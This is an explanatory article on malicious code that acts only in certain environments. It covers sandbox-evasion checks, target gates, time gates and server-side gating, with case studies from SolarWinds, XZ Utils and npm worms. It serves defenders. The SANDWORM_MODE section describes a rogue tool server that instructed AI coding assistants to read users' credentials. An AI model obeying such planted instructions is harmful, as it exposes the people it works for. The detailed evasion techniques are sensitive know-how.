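# Malicious code that acts only in certain environments, and how to detect and contain it

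## What is environment-gated malicious code?

Environment-gated malicious code is software that does harm only under certain conditions. It first checks some property of the machine, the user or the date. If the check fails, it behaves like an ordinary program, so anyone testing it in that environment sees nothing harmful. The technique suits software packages, which are ready-made components that developers download from public registries, because one package ends up on many kinds of machine and only some of them hold anything worth stealing.

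### From the registry to production

Suppose someone publishes a date-formatting package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. npm stores the package as an archive of files and doesn't run any of it. Security teams often examine new releases at this stage by downloading the archive and running it in an analysis sandbox, an isolated machine where they can monitor what suspect code does. The sandbox normally contains nothing to steal.

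Code from the package can run on a developer's laptop when the package is installed and when the developer starts a program that uses it. A package may include lifecycle scripts, which are commands that a package manager (the tool that fetches and installs packages) runs automatically during installation. Bun's *Lifecycle scripts*, a documentation page for one package manager, describes them as arbitrary shell commands, so they can do anything the developer could do by typing commands. npm's *scripts*, the equivalent page for another package manager, says the only valid use of an install script is to compile code that has to be built on the machine where it will run. When the developer starts a program that uses the package, the package's code runs as part of that program, so no script is needed.

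For years npm ran install scripts without requiring approval. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that version 12 runs them only for packages that the project has explicitly allowed. npm records the approvals in the project's package.json file, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) tells teams to commit them to the shared code, so an approval given on one laptop also applies on the other machines that install the project. Older versions of npm still run the scripts by default, and version 12 does not restrict code that runs when a program loads the package.

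A laptop often holds many of its owner's credentials. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 44% of the machines compromised in a 2025 attack known as Shai-Hulud 2 held more than ten secrets, and about one in twenty held over a hundred. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an article on the same data, gives totals of 6,943 machines and 33,185 distinct secrets. The secrets were in configuration files, command histories, editor settings, cached tokens and build output, and a working secret appeared in eight places on the same machine on average. The sample is not random, because it includes only machines that the attack had already reached.

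According to GitGuardian, 59% of these machines were continuous integration (CI) runners, which are usually short-lived machines that build and test code automatically after each change. A runner installs the date package afresh and then runs the project's tests, so malicious code in the package can run at the same two points as before, but with nobody at the keyboard. Runners often carry the credentials for publishing a release or changing a live service, which can be worth more to a thief than one person's passwords.

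AI coding agents, programs in which a language model writes code and runs commands, also install packages. They often do so in an agent sandbox, an isolated environment that lets the agent work without damaging anything outside it, unlike an analysis sandbox, which is for watching suspect code. What code can reach in an agent sandbox depends largely on the product. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase in the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with network access and the project's secrets. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has turned internet access on. So a lifecycle script that runs during setup may reach secrets that the same package's code cannot reach when the agent loads it later. Environment variables are named values that the operating system or a tool passes to every program it starts. OpenAI's *Cloud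 environments* adds that they stay in place for the whole task, so a password stored as a plain environment variable remains exposed throughout.

When an agent runs on a developer's own machine, it may be able to read far more than the project it is working on. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the project's directory but can read nearly the whole computer. That may include SSH keys, the files that log a developer in to servers. The sandbox's limit on network access keeps the commands from sending those keys elsewhere.

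The last environment is production, the servers that run the finished application for its users. There, the package runs alongside the application's database passwords and customer data. Many packages never reach production. For example, pnpm, another package manager, has an install option that leaves out packages needed only during development.

### Payloads, gates and logic bombs

The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the harm, such as stealing credentials. An environment gate is a condition on the program's surroundings that determines whether the payload runs.

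A target gate lets the malicious code run only on the machines the attacker wants. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of malware techniques, mentions programs that act only if certain files exist, the user has a particular name, or the machine has a specific network address. In the date package, a target gate might let the code run only on CI runners.

An avoidance gate stops the malicious behaviour when the code finds signs that someone is analysing it. *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) quotes an earlier definition by Naval and colleagues, in which malware detects a virtual or emulated machine and then either quits or imitates harmless behaviour. The paper criticises this definition as too narrow because it leaves out programs that check for other conditions to avoid, such as the presence of an antivirus product.

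A time gate holds the payload back until a delay or date has passed. *Representing and Reasoning about Dynamic Code* (2019) discusses an example condition that is true when the day of the month is at least 9 and the month is July or later. The condition becomes true on 9 July and false again on 1 August, so a tester who always worked in the first week of the month would never see the payload. Delays exploit the limited time anyone can spend watching a sample. *Command & Control* describes "stalling code", which runs on any machine before any malicious behaviour starts and can be a hundred times slower under monitoring than on a normal system.

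An attacker faces a trade-off when setting a gate. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a dissertation on compilers that secretly insert malicious code into the programs they build, calls the gate's condition a "trigger". The attack is more likely to be discovered if the trigger fires where the attacker did not intend, but it is disabled if the trigger fails to fire where intended.

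Environment-gated malware is a type of logic bomb, an older idea that refers to code someone hides in a program to do damage once a set condition is met. In environment-gated malware, the condition is a fact about the program's surroundings, which can include the date or time. In 2003, an administrator at the American company Medco Health Solutions planted a logic bomb set to go off on his birthday the following year. A programming error kept it from working. He corrected the error and reset the bomb for his next birthday, but a colleague found it a few months before then. Secrecy is part of the definition, so trial software that stops working after thirty days, as its maker said it would, is not a logic bomb.

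### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example outside malware. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The US settlements covered about 590,000 vehicles.

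*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, analyses the engine software. Regulators test a car on rollers and follow a published speed profile; the American cycle described in the paper lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The software checked whether the distance covered in the time elapsed stayed within the range that a known test would produce. Later versions added a steering check to some of the test profiles. If the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second, the software ruled those tests out, which makes sense because a car on rollers does not need to be steered.

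By default, the software treated the car as under test until something ruled a test out. Wrongly assuming a test only made the car run cleaner than necessary, whereas missing a real test could have exposed Volkswagen's cheat. Contag and colleagues point out that such a detector does not need to be accurate as long as its errors are one-sided. This is an avoidance gate, and malware authors can make the same choice if they are willing to lose some victims. Contag and colleagues also found a device in the Fiat 500X that used a timer.

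### Why every test can pass

A program's behaviour depends on its input and on its environment. Write x for the input and e for the environment, meaning everything around the program that it can observe, including the date and how long it has been running. Write N(x, e) for what the honest part of the program does. The gate is a function g(e), equal to 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. The behaviour B of the whole program is then:

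- B(x, e) = N(x, e), if g(e) = 0
- B(x, e) = N(x, e) plus the payload, if g(e) = 1

Testers cover only some set of environments, T. If g(e) = 0 for every e in T, then B(x, e) = N(x, e) for every input x and every e in T, so the program passes every test that N alone would pass, however many inputs the testers try. A team could run the date package on a million dates in one sandbox and learn nothing about how the gate behaves in other environments.

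Suppose the package can run in four environments and its payload is a harmless stand-in that prints "hello" after the date. The table shows the output for two versions of the package.

| Environment | Target gate, open only on the CI runner | Avoidance gate, closed only in the analysis sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis sandbox | date | date |
| Developer's laptop | date | date, hello |
| CI runner | date, hello | date, hello |
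| Agent sandbox | date | date, hello |

A defender who tests only in the analysis sandbox judges both versions safe. Adding the laptop exposes the avoidance gate but not the target gate. There are 15 possible test sets containing at least one of the four environments. Only one, the analysis sandbox by itself, misses the avoidance gate, while seven miss the target gate because they leave out the one environment where it opens. In general, if a gate is open in k environments out of n, then 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible test sets miss it, so gates that open in fewer environments are harder to catch. These counts are not probabilities, because defenders don't choose environments at random. Testing only in the analysis sandbox is a natural choice, and it is the only test set that misses both gates.

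Adding a date condition doubles the number of cases. If the target gate also waits for 1 March, each of the four places has a case before that date and a case after it, and the gate is open in only one of the eight. A team that tested in all four places in February would still see only dates.

Even when the gated code runs, a test fails only if it checks for something that code does. If the package wrote "hello" to a log file, a test suite that checked only the dates would pass on every machine in the table.

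### Honest software checks its surroundings too

The honest behaviour N often depends on e too. In April 2020 GitHub (2020) announced that its CI runners would set an environment variable named CI to "true" by default, and GitHub's current reference lists the value as "always" true. Ordinary tools read that variable for good reasons. When pnpm detects CI, it will not install a project whose lockfile (the record of exact package versions) needs an update, while on a laptop it may update the file. The basic set-up in *Configuration*, part of the documentation for the website-testing tool Playwright, retries a failed test twice in CI and not at all elsewhere. npm advises people who write lifecycle scripts to "inspect the env" before they decide where to put files.

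A scanner that flagged every program reading the CI variable would therefore flag some ordinary tools. The check is a reason to inspect the code it controls, because any evidence of malice will be in that code. In pnpm, the check triggers a stricter install, and the documentation describes both this behavior and the setting that turns CI detection off.

### Reading the code and running it

Static analysis means examining code without running it. An analyst or a tool can follow both branches of a condition on any machine, so an unmet condition does not by itself hide the payload. Contag and colleagues built a static analysis tool, ran it on 926 versions of engine software and identified 406 potential defeat devices.

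Dynamic analysis means running a program and recording what it does, such as opening files, starting other programs and making network connections. It can show what the program does even where the code is too tangled to read. But it covers only the environments where someone ran the program, and only for as long as they let it run.

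## What can a program find out about where it is running?

An ordinary program can learn a great deal about its surroundings without administrator rights, because operating systems and tools make this information available to legitimate software. An environment gate therefore does not have to break into anything. Most of the documented cases below come from ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attacker techniques, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The October version has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

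### Environment variables and CI runners

CI runners are easy to recognise because CI services label them on purpose. Command-line tools are normally written for someone at a keyboard, so they may colour their output or stop to ask a question. On a runner, the colour codes clutter the log, and an unanswered question can hold up the job until it times out. CI services therefore set environment variables that tools can check before doing either. GitHub's *Variables reference* says developers can use one of these, GITHUB_ACTIONS, to distinguish tests run on GitHub Actions from tests run on their own machines. GitLab sets CI to "true" in every job, according to its *Predefined CI/CD variables reference*.

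GitHub's labels also include the names of the repository and its owner, the event that started the job, and whether the runner belongs to GitHub or to the project. A legitimate tool might use these details to label a test report, but a target gate could use them to run malicious code only in one company's project.

Tool authors rarely keep track of every CI service's environment variables themselves. They can use the open-source library *ci-info*, which recognises 50 CI services by name. Its npm page showed nearly 58 million downloads a week in April 2025. Automated installs inflate that number, but CI detection is clearly routine.

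A program can trust a marker only as far as it can trust whoever set it. GitHub does not let a job overwrite variables whose names begin with GITHUB_ or RUNNER_, although a job can currently change CI. On a laptop or in an analysis sandbox, anyone can set any of these variables to any value, and setting CI to "false" turns off ci-info's detection. Defenders can therefore easily imitate a runner's markers, as well as those that some AI coding agents set.

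Reading an environment variable leaves almost no trace, because its value is already in the program's own memory. Unless the program starts a separate command to list the variables, logs of new processes, opened files and network connections don't record the read, and the only evidence is in the code.

According to MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* (2019), TeamPCP Cloud Stealer checked that it was on a developer's machine rather than on GitHub Actions before it ran a script to maintain its access. Lasting access is of little use on a runner that will soon be shut down.

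### Files, processes and names

Programs find their settings and the tools they need by looking for files in known places. The same lookup can identify a type of machine. MITRE lists a version of the Akira ransomware that fails to run unless it finds a storage directory belonging to VMware's ESXi servers. A file can also identify a specific build. SUNSPOT, which attackers used to tamper with SolarWinds' Orion software during its build, replaced a source file only if its checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, matched the expected value. A defender can easily create a directory but would struggle to reproduce a source file that only one company has. File auditing can record these lookups, though an ordinary package installation opens so many files that one more is hard to notice.

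The operating system also keeps track of which process started which, so that a parent process can collect its child's result. A program can follow this chain to see whether a package manager or a test tool launched it, and legitimate programs do this to adapt to the terminal they are in. Sagerunex, a backdoor used for espionage, checks that it is running as a Windows service. Other malware examines all running processes. HiddenFace, for example, quits if it finds certain analysis tools. This check is an unreliable way to detect an analyst, because developers use debuggers too and an analyst can rename a tool. A command that lists processes appears in process logs, but a direct request to the operating system for the same list is less visible.

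Legitimate programs read a computer's host name, which identifies it on a network, and the user name, for example to label log entries or find a home directory. Mispadu, which steals banking details, stops if the computer's name is "JOHN-PC", according to MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion: System Checks* (2020). Defenders can defeat that check by renaming the machine. DEADEYE checks the host name, the network domain or the serial number of a disk to confirm that it has reached an intended victim. An analyst who has the file but does not know the victim may be unable to supply the right value. Commands such as "hostname" show up in logs, but many legitimate scripts run them too.

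### Location and language

A program can estimate which country a machine is in, and whether it is in a data centre, by checking its network address against public records of who holds which addresses. It can also read the machine's language, keyboard layout and time zone settings. Legitimate software uses all of this information, for instance to choose a nearby download server or show the right local time. MITRE's *System Time Discovery* (2017) notes that attackers can use the time zone to help choose victims. Some versions of StrelaStealer run only if the keyboard layout or language is on a list, while the LockBit 2.0 ransomware avoids machines set to languages of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

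A program can easily misjudge its location. A virtual private network can make a laptop appear to be in another country, and a CI runner's IP address usually reveals the location of the data centre rather than the customer. A program can read a language setting without any network traffic, but to learn its public IP address it normally has to contact an outside service, which a date-formatting package, for example, has little reason to do.

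### Hardware and virtual machines

Most analysis sandboxes are virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. *Navigating the Vast Ocean of Sandbox Evasions* (Idrizovic, Jung and colleagues, 2022) explains why these are hard to disguise. A virtual machine has to present some hardware to the operating system inside it, and that hardware is often recognisable, such as a network card model that has been out of production for years. Helper programs and drivers give further clues, and the processor often reports that it is virtual. Operating systems need this information to load the right drivers, and ordinary programs count processors to decide how much work to do at once. The MegaCortex ransomware counted processors to avoid sandboxes, which often have few.

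Running in a virtual machine is weak evidence that an analyst is watching, because cloud servers and hosted CI runners are usually virtual machines too. Malware that refuses to act on any virtual machine therefore misses many valuable victims. Contagious Interview is a North Korean campaign that lures developers with fake job interviews. According to MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019), the attackers instead asked victims to turn off Docker and other containers, which would have isolated the malware from the rest of the machine.

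Because each sign is weak, some malware combines several. Joe Security's *Inside ScarfaceStealer's Sandbox-Aware Anti-Analysis System* (2026) describes an information stealer that arrived in a file named ClaudeMythos.exe. Its final stage adds up a score from 11 checks of things such as hardware, user names, running processes and timing. If the score is too high, the program shows an endless series of message boxes and never runs its payload.

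Write sᵢ(e) = 1 if suspicious sign i is present in environment e and 0 if it is not, wᵢ for the weight of that sign, and θ for the limit. The gate is then:

- g(e) = 1, if w₁s₁(e) + … + wₙsₙ(e) < θ
- g(e) = 0 otherwise

Suppose there are three signs with weights 3, 2 and 2, the limit is 4, and a sandbox shows all three. Its score is 7. Removing any one sign leaves a score of at least 4, so the gate stays closed, and a tester who fixes one sign at a time, restoring it before trying the next, sees no change. Removing any two opens the gate. A sandbox can therefore pass while still showing some signs. When Joe Security tested its reconstruction of the scoring, one check still counted against the host machine, but the gate opened. After the company adjusted its sandbox, the real sample ran and revealed its next stage.

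An earlier stage of the same malware ran separate hardware checks, any of which could end the program. But if its query about the graphics card failed, the program continued as though the machine were real. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, treated the car as under test until something ruled that out.

### The clock and signs of human use

Programs routinely read the clock to timestamp log entries or check whether a saved file is out of date. They can also read the machine's uptime, the time since it last started. A desktop computer may have been on for days, whereas an analysis sandbox has often just started. CI runners have often just started too, so a short uptime is ambiguous in the same way as virtual hardware.

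A program can use the clock to decide when to act without learning anything about the machine. In the 2023 attack on customers of the phone-software company 3CX, the malware picked a random date one to four weeks ahead and slept until then, according to MITRE's *Delay Execution* (2025). Sandboxes can respond by making time appear to pass faster, and some malware checks for that. MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion: Time Based Checks* (2020) describes EvilBunny, which took readings from three time sources before and after a pause and stopped if they indicated a sandbox. Reading the clock is too common to justify an alert by itself. MITRE suggests looking for a delay followed by new files, network connections or access to sensitive parts of the system.

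People leave traces on the computers they use, including browser histories, documents and mouse movements. Idrizovic and colleagues call the accumulated files "pocket litter", an espionage term for items in someone's pockets that can support or undermine their story. MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion: User Activity Based Checks* (2020) reports that the loader for the Okrum backdoor waited until someone had pressed the left mouse button at least three times. Legitimate programs use some of the same information. For example, a chat application marks someone as away when the mouse has been still for a while.

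Sandbox operators can simulate clicks and add plausible files, so these signs do not prove that a person is present. Nobody uses a mouse on a CI runner or a production server, so the absence of such signs does not prove that an analyst is present. Checking for them does leave better evidence than reading an environment variable, because few packages have a good reason to read a browser's bookmarks or a user's command history. MITRE lists both as things to monitor. An alert when a program reads these files is useful even if there is no gate, because credential thieves read them too.

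### How ATT&CK classifies the checks

ATT&CK has two main entries for this behaviour. Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion (T1497) covers avoidance gates, where code looks for signs of analysis and continues if it finds none. Execution Guardrails (T1480) covers target gates, where code looks for an expected value on the target and continues only if it finds a match. MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) split the Defense Evasion category in two, and both entries now come under Stealth. Detection rules written earlier may still use the old name.

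MITRE's examples don't always fit its definitions. It lists LockBit 2.0 and HiddenFace under guardrails, although both check for something to avoid and stop if they find it. Delay Execution (T1678) has been a separate entry since September 2025, but the older entry on time-based checks still includes many plain delays. T1497 even includes Mini Shai-Hulud, a malware family that ran its file-wiping code at random, only one time in six, even on machines in the countries it targeted. If each run is independent, the probability that six test runs on a suitable machine all miss that code is (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. Defenders therefore can't reliably separate target gates from avoidance gates by ATT&CK number and have to look at what each check does.

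In a guardrail called environmental keying, the attacker encrypts the payload and derives the decryption key from a property of the target machine. An analyst who doesn't know the right value has only the encrypted data. For example, the backdoor ROKRAT needs a particular host name to decrypt important text inside it, according to the environmental keying page of MITRE's *Execution Guardrails*.

MITRE says that preventive controls cannot easily stop T1497 (Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion), because the checks use normal system features. For T1480 (Execution Guardrails) it recommends "Do Not Mitigate", because a guardrail may protect machines that the attacker did not mean to harm, and a control that interfered with it could expose them. MITRE advises defenders to block the attacker's tools earlier in the attack and to look for malicious behaviour afterwards. This advice is for machines in real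 use. In an analysis sandbox with nothing to lose, the defender wants the guardrail's conditions to be met so that the malicious code runs.

For detection, MITRE recommends looking at sequences of events. Its *Multi-Platform Execution Guardrails Environmental Validation Detection Strategy* (2025) describes a program that quickly collects facts about a machine, then performs a decryption or a conditional step, and then runs something or connects to the network. For Windows, it suggests starting with a threshold of four different kinds of discovery within 300 seconds, which each organisation should adjust to its normal activity. The counterpart for T1497, *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion via System Checks across Windows, Linux, macOS* (2025), also considers which program launched the checks. A burst of hardware queries is more suspicious from a process that a word processor started than from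 an inventory tool.

This approach suits malware that surveys a machine thoroughly, but it works less well for packages on developers' machines and CI runners. Legitimate build scripts can trigger the alert because they often run several system commands in a row to check what they can compile. A gate that reads a single environment variable may not produce any of the four events. The second half of MITRE's advice still applies to these packages, because a payload that steals credentials has to read them and send them somewhere, whatever gate came first.

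### Gates on the attacker's server

An attacker can also move the gate from the victim's machine to a server. Suppose the date package downloads a list of public holidays from its author's server each time it starts, and runs the reply as code. The server receives the network address behind each request and headers such as the user-agent, a line of text in which software identifies itself. It can use these to send a real list of holidays to a security company and a payload to everyone else. An analyst who follows both branches of every condition in the package will find neither the gate nor the payload, because both are on the server.

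MITRE reports that the servers behind Contagious Interview checked each requester's location, request headers and environment before delivering a payload. The Torisma malware went only to victims whose network addresses were on an approved list. The WIRTE group's servers checked location and user-agent to avoid sending payloads to sandboxes. Raspberry Robin used cookie values to check that a request for its second stage came from its own downloader, so an analyst who copied the web address and requested the file separately might not get it.

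Attackers can also change the server's reply at any time. A script that TeamPCP Cloud Stealer installed requested further payloads every 50 minutes and stopped if the reply contained the word "YouTube". The attackers could therefore withhold the next stage from every victim and release it later, without changing any code that a defender had already examined.

Server-side gates also have weaknesses. The sender of a request chooses the user-agent text, so an analyst can imitate a victim's. A network address may belong to a whole company or a virtual private network, so the server may refuse a real victim or serve a researcher. To learn more than the request reveals, the attacker has to put code on the requesting machine to collect and send the information, and defenders can find that code.

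The step that downloads and runs new code also stays visible in the package and in network logs. Saving the server's reply is worthwhile, but it records only what the server sent to one address at one moment. Even if an investigator receives only the holiday list, the package can still run whatever the server sends next time.

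## What have real attacks checked before acting?

Researchers can usually tell what malware checked by taking it apart. It is harder to tell how much the check helped the attacker, because code that went unnoticed with a check might have gone unnoticed without one. In two older attacks on narrow targets, the attackers used checks to try to stay hidden for months, while the package worms of 2025 and 2026 often needed only a few undisturbed minutes.

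### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. Intruders first got into its development environment on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021), and soon began testing ways to insert code into Orion. They later used malware called SUNSPOT, which ran on the server that built Orion and added a backdoor called SUNBURST to the software. Customers installed the backdoor with a routine update.

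CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the first one worked. Every second, SUNSPOT looked for Microsoft's build tool among the running processes and read its command line to see whether it was compiling Orion. SUNSPOT changed files only during Orion builds, when it swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor and restored the original after the build finished.

The attackers seem to have worried most about a failed build, which SolarWinds' developers would have investigated. This explains the checksum test, because the swap might have broken the build if the developers had edited the file since the attackers prepared their version. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings around the lines they added and gave themselves a way to stop SUNSPOT without interrupting a swap. Anyone who reviewed the source code between builds would have found nothing wrong with it.

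*SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes several checks made by the SUNBURST backdoor, which shipped in the finished Orion product. The backdoor first confirmed that it was running inside the expected Orion process. It then waited until its file reached a randomly chosen age between 12 and 14 days. It stopped if the machine did not belong to a Windows domain, which companies use to manage their computers as a group. It also stopped if the domain was on a short list. Many of the listed names suggested laboratories or test networks, and Eckels and colleagues suspect the domains were SolarWinds' own. A researcher who ran the file by itself on a new standalone machine could easily have failed the first three checks.

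SUNBURST also looked for security products and analysis tools. If it found a listed process or driver, it paused and tried again later. If it found a listed service, it changed the Windows settings to stop the service from starting after the next reboot, and later continued as though the service were not on its list. Most avoidance gates only make malware hold off, but this one could also disable some of the software it was checking for. Eckels and colleagues point out that running a listed product did not always protect a customer.

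Another check took place on the attackers' server. SUNBURST encoded the victim's domain name in the internet names it looked up, and the reply made it keep waiting, start taking commands or shut down for good. The attackers had many victims to choose from, because SolarWinds delivered the update to up to 18,000 customers, according to Vumetric's *'Sunspot' Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product* (2021). The lookups also left evidence of who the victims were. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky studied more than 1,700 lookup records and recovered parts of over 1,000 target names, according to Global Security Mag's *Kaspersky shares initial analysis into the Sunburst malware*.

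FireEye, a security company that the attackers had also broken into, disclosed the backdoor on 13 December 2020. Eckels and colleagues believe that the checks helped SUNBURST evade detection for seven months. That is plausible, particularly for the two-week wait, which is far longer than a typical sandbox run. But SUNBURST also carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature and disguised its traffic as Orion's own, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed. Some customers may have noticed something earlier. SC Media reports that SolarWinds later identified two support inquiries that appeared related to the attack.

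### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In early 2024, someone who could publish its releases put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor targeted SSH servers, which handle remote logins. Freund (2024) made it public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

The attacker hid most of the code in compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was only in the release archives, which people download to compile the software, not in the repository where developers review each other's changes. When someone compiled an archive, a hidden script examined the build. It continued only if the build was for a common type of processor and used a particular set of compiling tools. The build also had to be producing a Debian or RPM package, the two main package formats for Linux,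 so anyone who compiled the same archive by hand got a clean library.

Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. It also suits the target, since most servers get their software as packages. A single condition can therefore be both a target gate and an avoidance gate, and investigators may not be able to tell from the code alone which the attacker intended.

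The backdoor made a second set of checks when a program used the compiled library. The program had to be the SSH server in its usual location, and its environment variables had to look like those of a system service instead of a terminal session. The backdoor stayed inactive if it found debugging settings, and it appeared to detect some debuggers as well. Because of these checks, the symptoms disappeared when Freund started the server by hand, which initially hindered the investigation.

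Over several weeks, Freund had noticed slow logins on Debian's development version and errors from valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, a software developer and not a security researcher, recorded what the processor did with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the recordings diverged. Most of the delay came after the backdoor's checks had passed, while it searched memory for the functions to hijack.

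The checks could not hide the backdoor from Freund because he was using the kind of system it targeted. By then, the two versions had reached few Linux distributions, mostly in pre-release form. Finding the backdoor still took a lot of luck. If its search had been ten times faster, the half-second delay would have been a twentieth of a second, which few people would notice.

### The Checkmarx npm campaign

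Some attacks on npm have also been narrowly targeted. In 2018, malicious code in the event-stream package carried a payload encrypted so that only one application's project could decrypt it. A campaign from 2022 targeted more broadly, trying to exclude only defenders.

Checkmarx's *New Technique Used by Attackers in NPM to Avoid Detection*, published on 8 June 2022, covers 14 packages that the security company found over a few weeks. The attackers used dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private one and hopes that the company's tools will fetch the public copy. For each package, they released a burst of malicious versions with very high numbers, such as 3.758.11, followed by a harmless version with a low number. npm treated the harmless version as the latest, so a scanner that checked only the latest version would have found nothing.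 A project that accepted any update within version 3 would still have installed a malicious one.

Before sending all of the machine's environment variables to the attackers, the payload compared some of the variables' values with a list and quit if it found a match. The list included user names, home directories and package download addresses that the attackers associated with sandboxes. Some entries required several values to match, which would have made the filter less likely to exclude real victims. The payload also quit when the machine had unusually few environment variables.

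The list grew during the weeks that Checkmarx watched, which Checkmarx took as a sign that the attackers were learning. They may have learned from sandboxes that ran early versions of the payload. Any such sandbox with a working network connection would have sent the attackers its own variables, which they could then add to the filter. If so, the malicious code in a campaign like this may act only once in a sandbox with a fixed user name before the attackers filter that name out.

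Checkmarx found the packages despite the filter, and defenders could use the filter's list to see which environments the attackers wanted to avoid. A company that runs sandboxes could check the list for its own settings and change them. Some of the packages were obfuscated, or deliberately made hard to read, so defenders had to decipher the code before they could read the list.

### Shai-Hulud 2.0

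The first Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread between npm packages, infected hundreds of them in September 2025. Shai-Hulud 2.0, the attack behind the GitGuardian figures on stolen secrets, followed on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads.

According to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), the attackers started with legitimate projects, abusing a GitHub Actions feature that can run an outsider's proposed change with access to the project's secrets. Once the worm had a victim's npm token, it published infected versions of up to 100 of that person's packages. Each version had a lifecycle script that started the worm before the rest of the installation. Wiz traced 99% of infections to that script.

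The worm then checked whether it was on a CI runner by looking for environment variables belonging to several CI services (Pellitteri, 2025, *Return of the Shai-Hulud worm affects over 25,000 GitHub repositories*). If it found one, it ran its payload immediately, during the install. Otherwise it started a second copy of itself in the background and let the first copy finish without an error. The developer saw an ordinary install while the second copy searched the machine for credentials.

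The payload ran in both environments, and the check decided only how visibly it ran. This is therefore not strictly an environment gate, but it can affect testing in much the same way. A sandbox without CI variables could have missed the theft if it stopped recording when the install command finished. Recording for a few more minutes would have given it a good chance of catching the theft.

It can be hard to tell which checks in the worm's main file are the attackers' own, because the file also included all the libraries the worm used. SafeDep's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm Supply Chain Attack Technical Analysis* lists seven CI variables and prints a piece of code as evidence, but that code closely matches part of supports-color, a legitimate library that checks for CI when deciding whether to print text in colour. Some of the worm's CI detection was therefore probably harmless. The check that Pellitteri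 describes is better evidence because it leads directly to the malicious function. SafeDep also found that the malware tried to gain administrator rights on GitHub's runners, which is clearly the attackers' work.

The worm's behaviour also depended on the victim's credentials. It could spread only if it found a working npm token. According to Datadog Security Labs, it tried to delete the user's home directory if it found no npm credentials and no usable GitHub token, even among those it had already stolen from other victims. Pellitteri gives a simpler condition, the absence of an npm token. Under either condition, an analyst running the worm in a sealed sandbox without credentials would have seen it destroy files, and might not have realised that it could also spread.

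Wiz recovered about 24,000 files describing the infected systems, roughly half of them unique, and estimated that only 23% of infections were on developers' machines. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports from the same research that 76% were in containers. GitGuardian found that 59% of infected machines were CI runners, a lower share than Wiz's numbers imply. Part of the gap may come from repeated CI jobs, which Wiz warns can upload the same data several times. Neither figure shows that the CI check helped the worm, because runners install packages all day and would have made up a large share of the victims anyway.

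The worm was soon discovered. It uploaded what it stole to public GitHub repositories that all had the same description, so anyone could search for them. Aikido, another security company, was the first to publicise the attack, and the last infected package that Datadog Security Labs saw appeared at 6 p.m. UTC on the first day. Running in the background may have kept individual developers from interrupting the theft, but it did little to hide the campaign. About a week later, Wiz found that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked, so the theft could still do harm after the attack was public.

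Infections also continued on developers' machines. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* attributes more than 90% of the later ones to one infected code editor extension. The extension registry withdrew the bad version on 26 November and went back to the previous one, but editors that already had the bad version kept it because there was no newer release to install. Malicious code can survive on a developer's machine for weeks, which gives an attacker time to wait.

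### SANDWORM_MODE

The next worm did wait before acting. The security company Socket described it in February 2026 and named it after a setting in its code. SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE* reports 19 packages from two publishers, with names that imitated popular packages, including misspellings of supports-color and Claude Code. The malicious code ran when a program loaded the package and needed no lifecycle script, so npm's new limits on install scripts would not have stopped it.

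The SANDWORM_MODE attack on npm had two stages. On a developer's machine, the first began after a pause of 5 to 30 seconds, according to SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack*. It collected tokens, passwords and cryptocurrency keys, and immediately sent any such keys to the attackers. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) puts the delay before the second stage at 48 to 96 hours. That stage contained the code for spreading to other packages, uploading the remaining secrets and staying on the machine. It also installed a rogue tool server that instructed AI coding assistants to read the user's credentials. On a CI runner, the malware skipped both delays.

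The second delay had a fixed part of 48 hours and an extra part that varied between machines. Write t for the current time, t₀ for the time of installation and J(e) for the extra delay, which was between 0 and 48 hours. The gate for the second stage was then:

- g(e) = 1, if e is a CI runner
- g(e) = 1, if e is any other machine and t ≥ t₀ + 48 hours + J(e)
- g(e) = 0 otherwise

SafeDep found that the malware calculated J from the names of the computer and the user, so each machine always got the same delay but a company's machines would activate at different times. Suppose 11 laptops install the package together and their extra delays are spread evenly at random over the 48 hours. On average, the first laptop's delay would end after 52 hours and the last one's after 92. A team that caught the first activation would have about 40 hours to clean the other laptops before the last delay ended,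 though it should still assume that the attackers already had any cryptocurrency keys.

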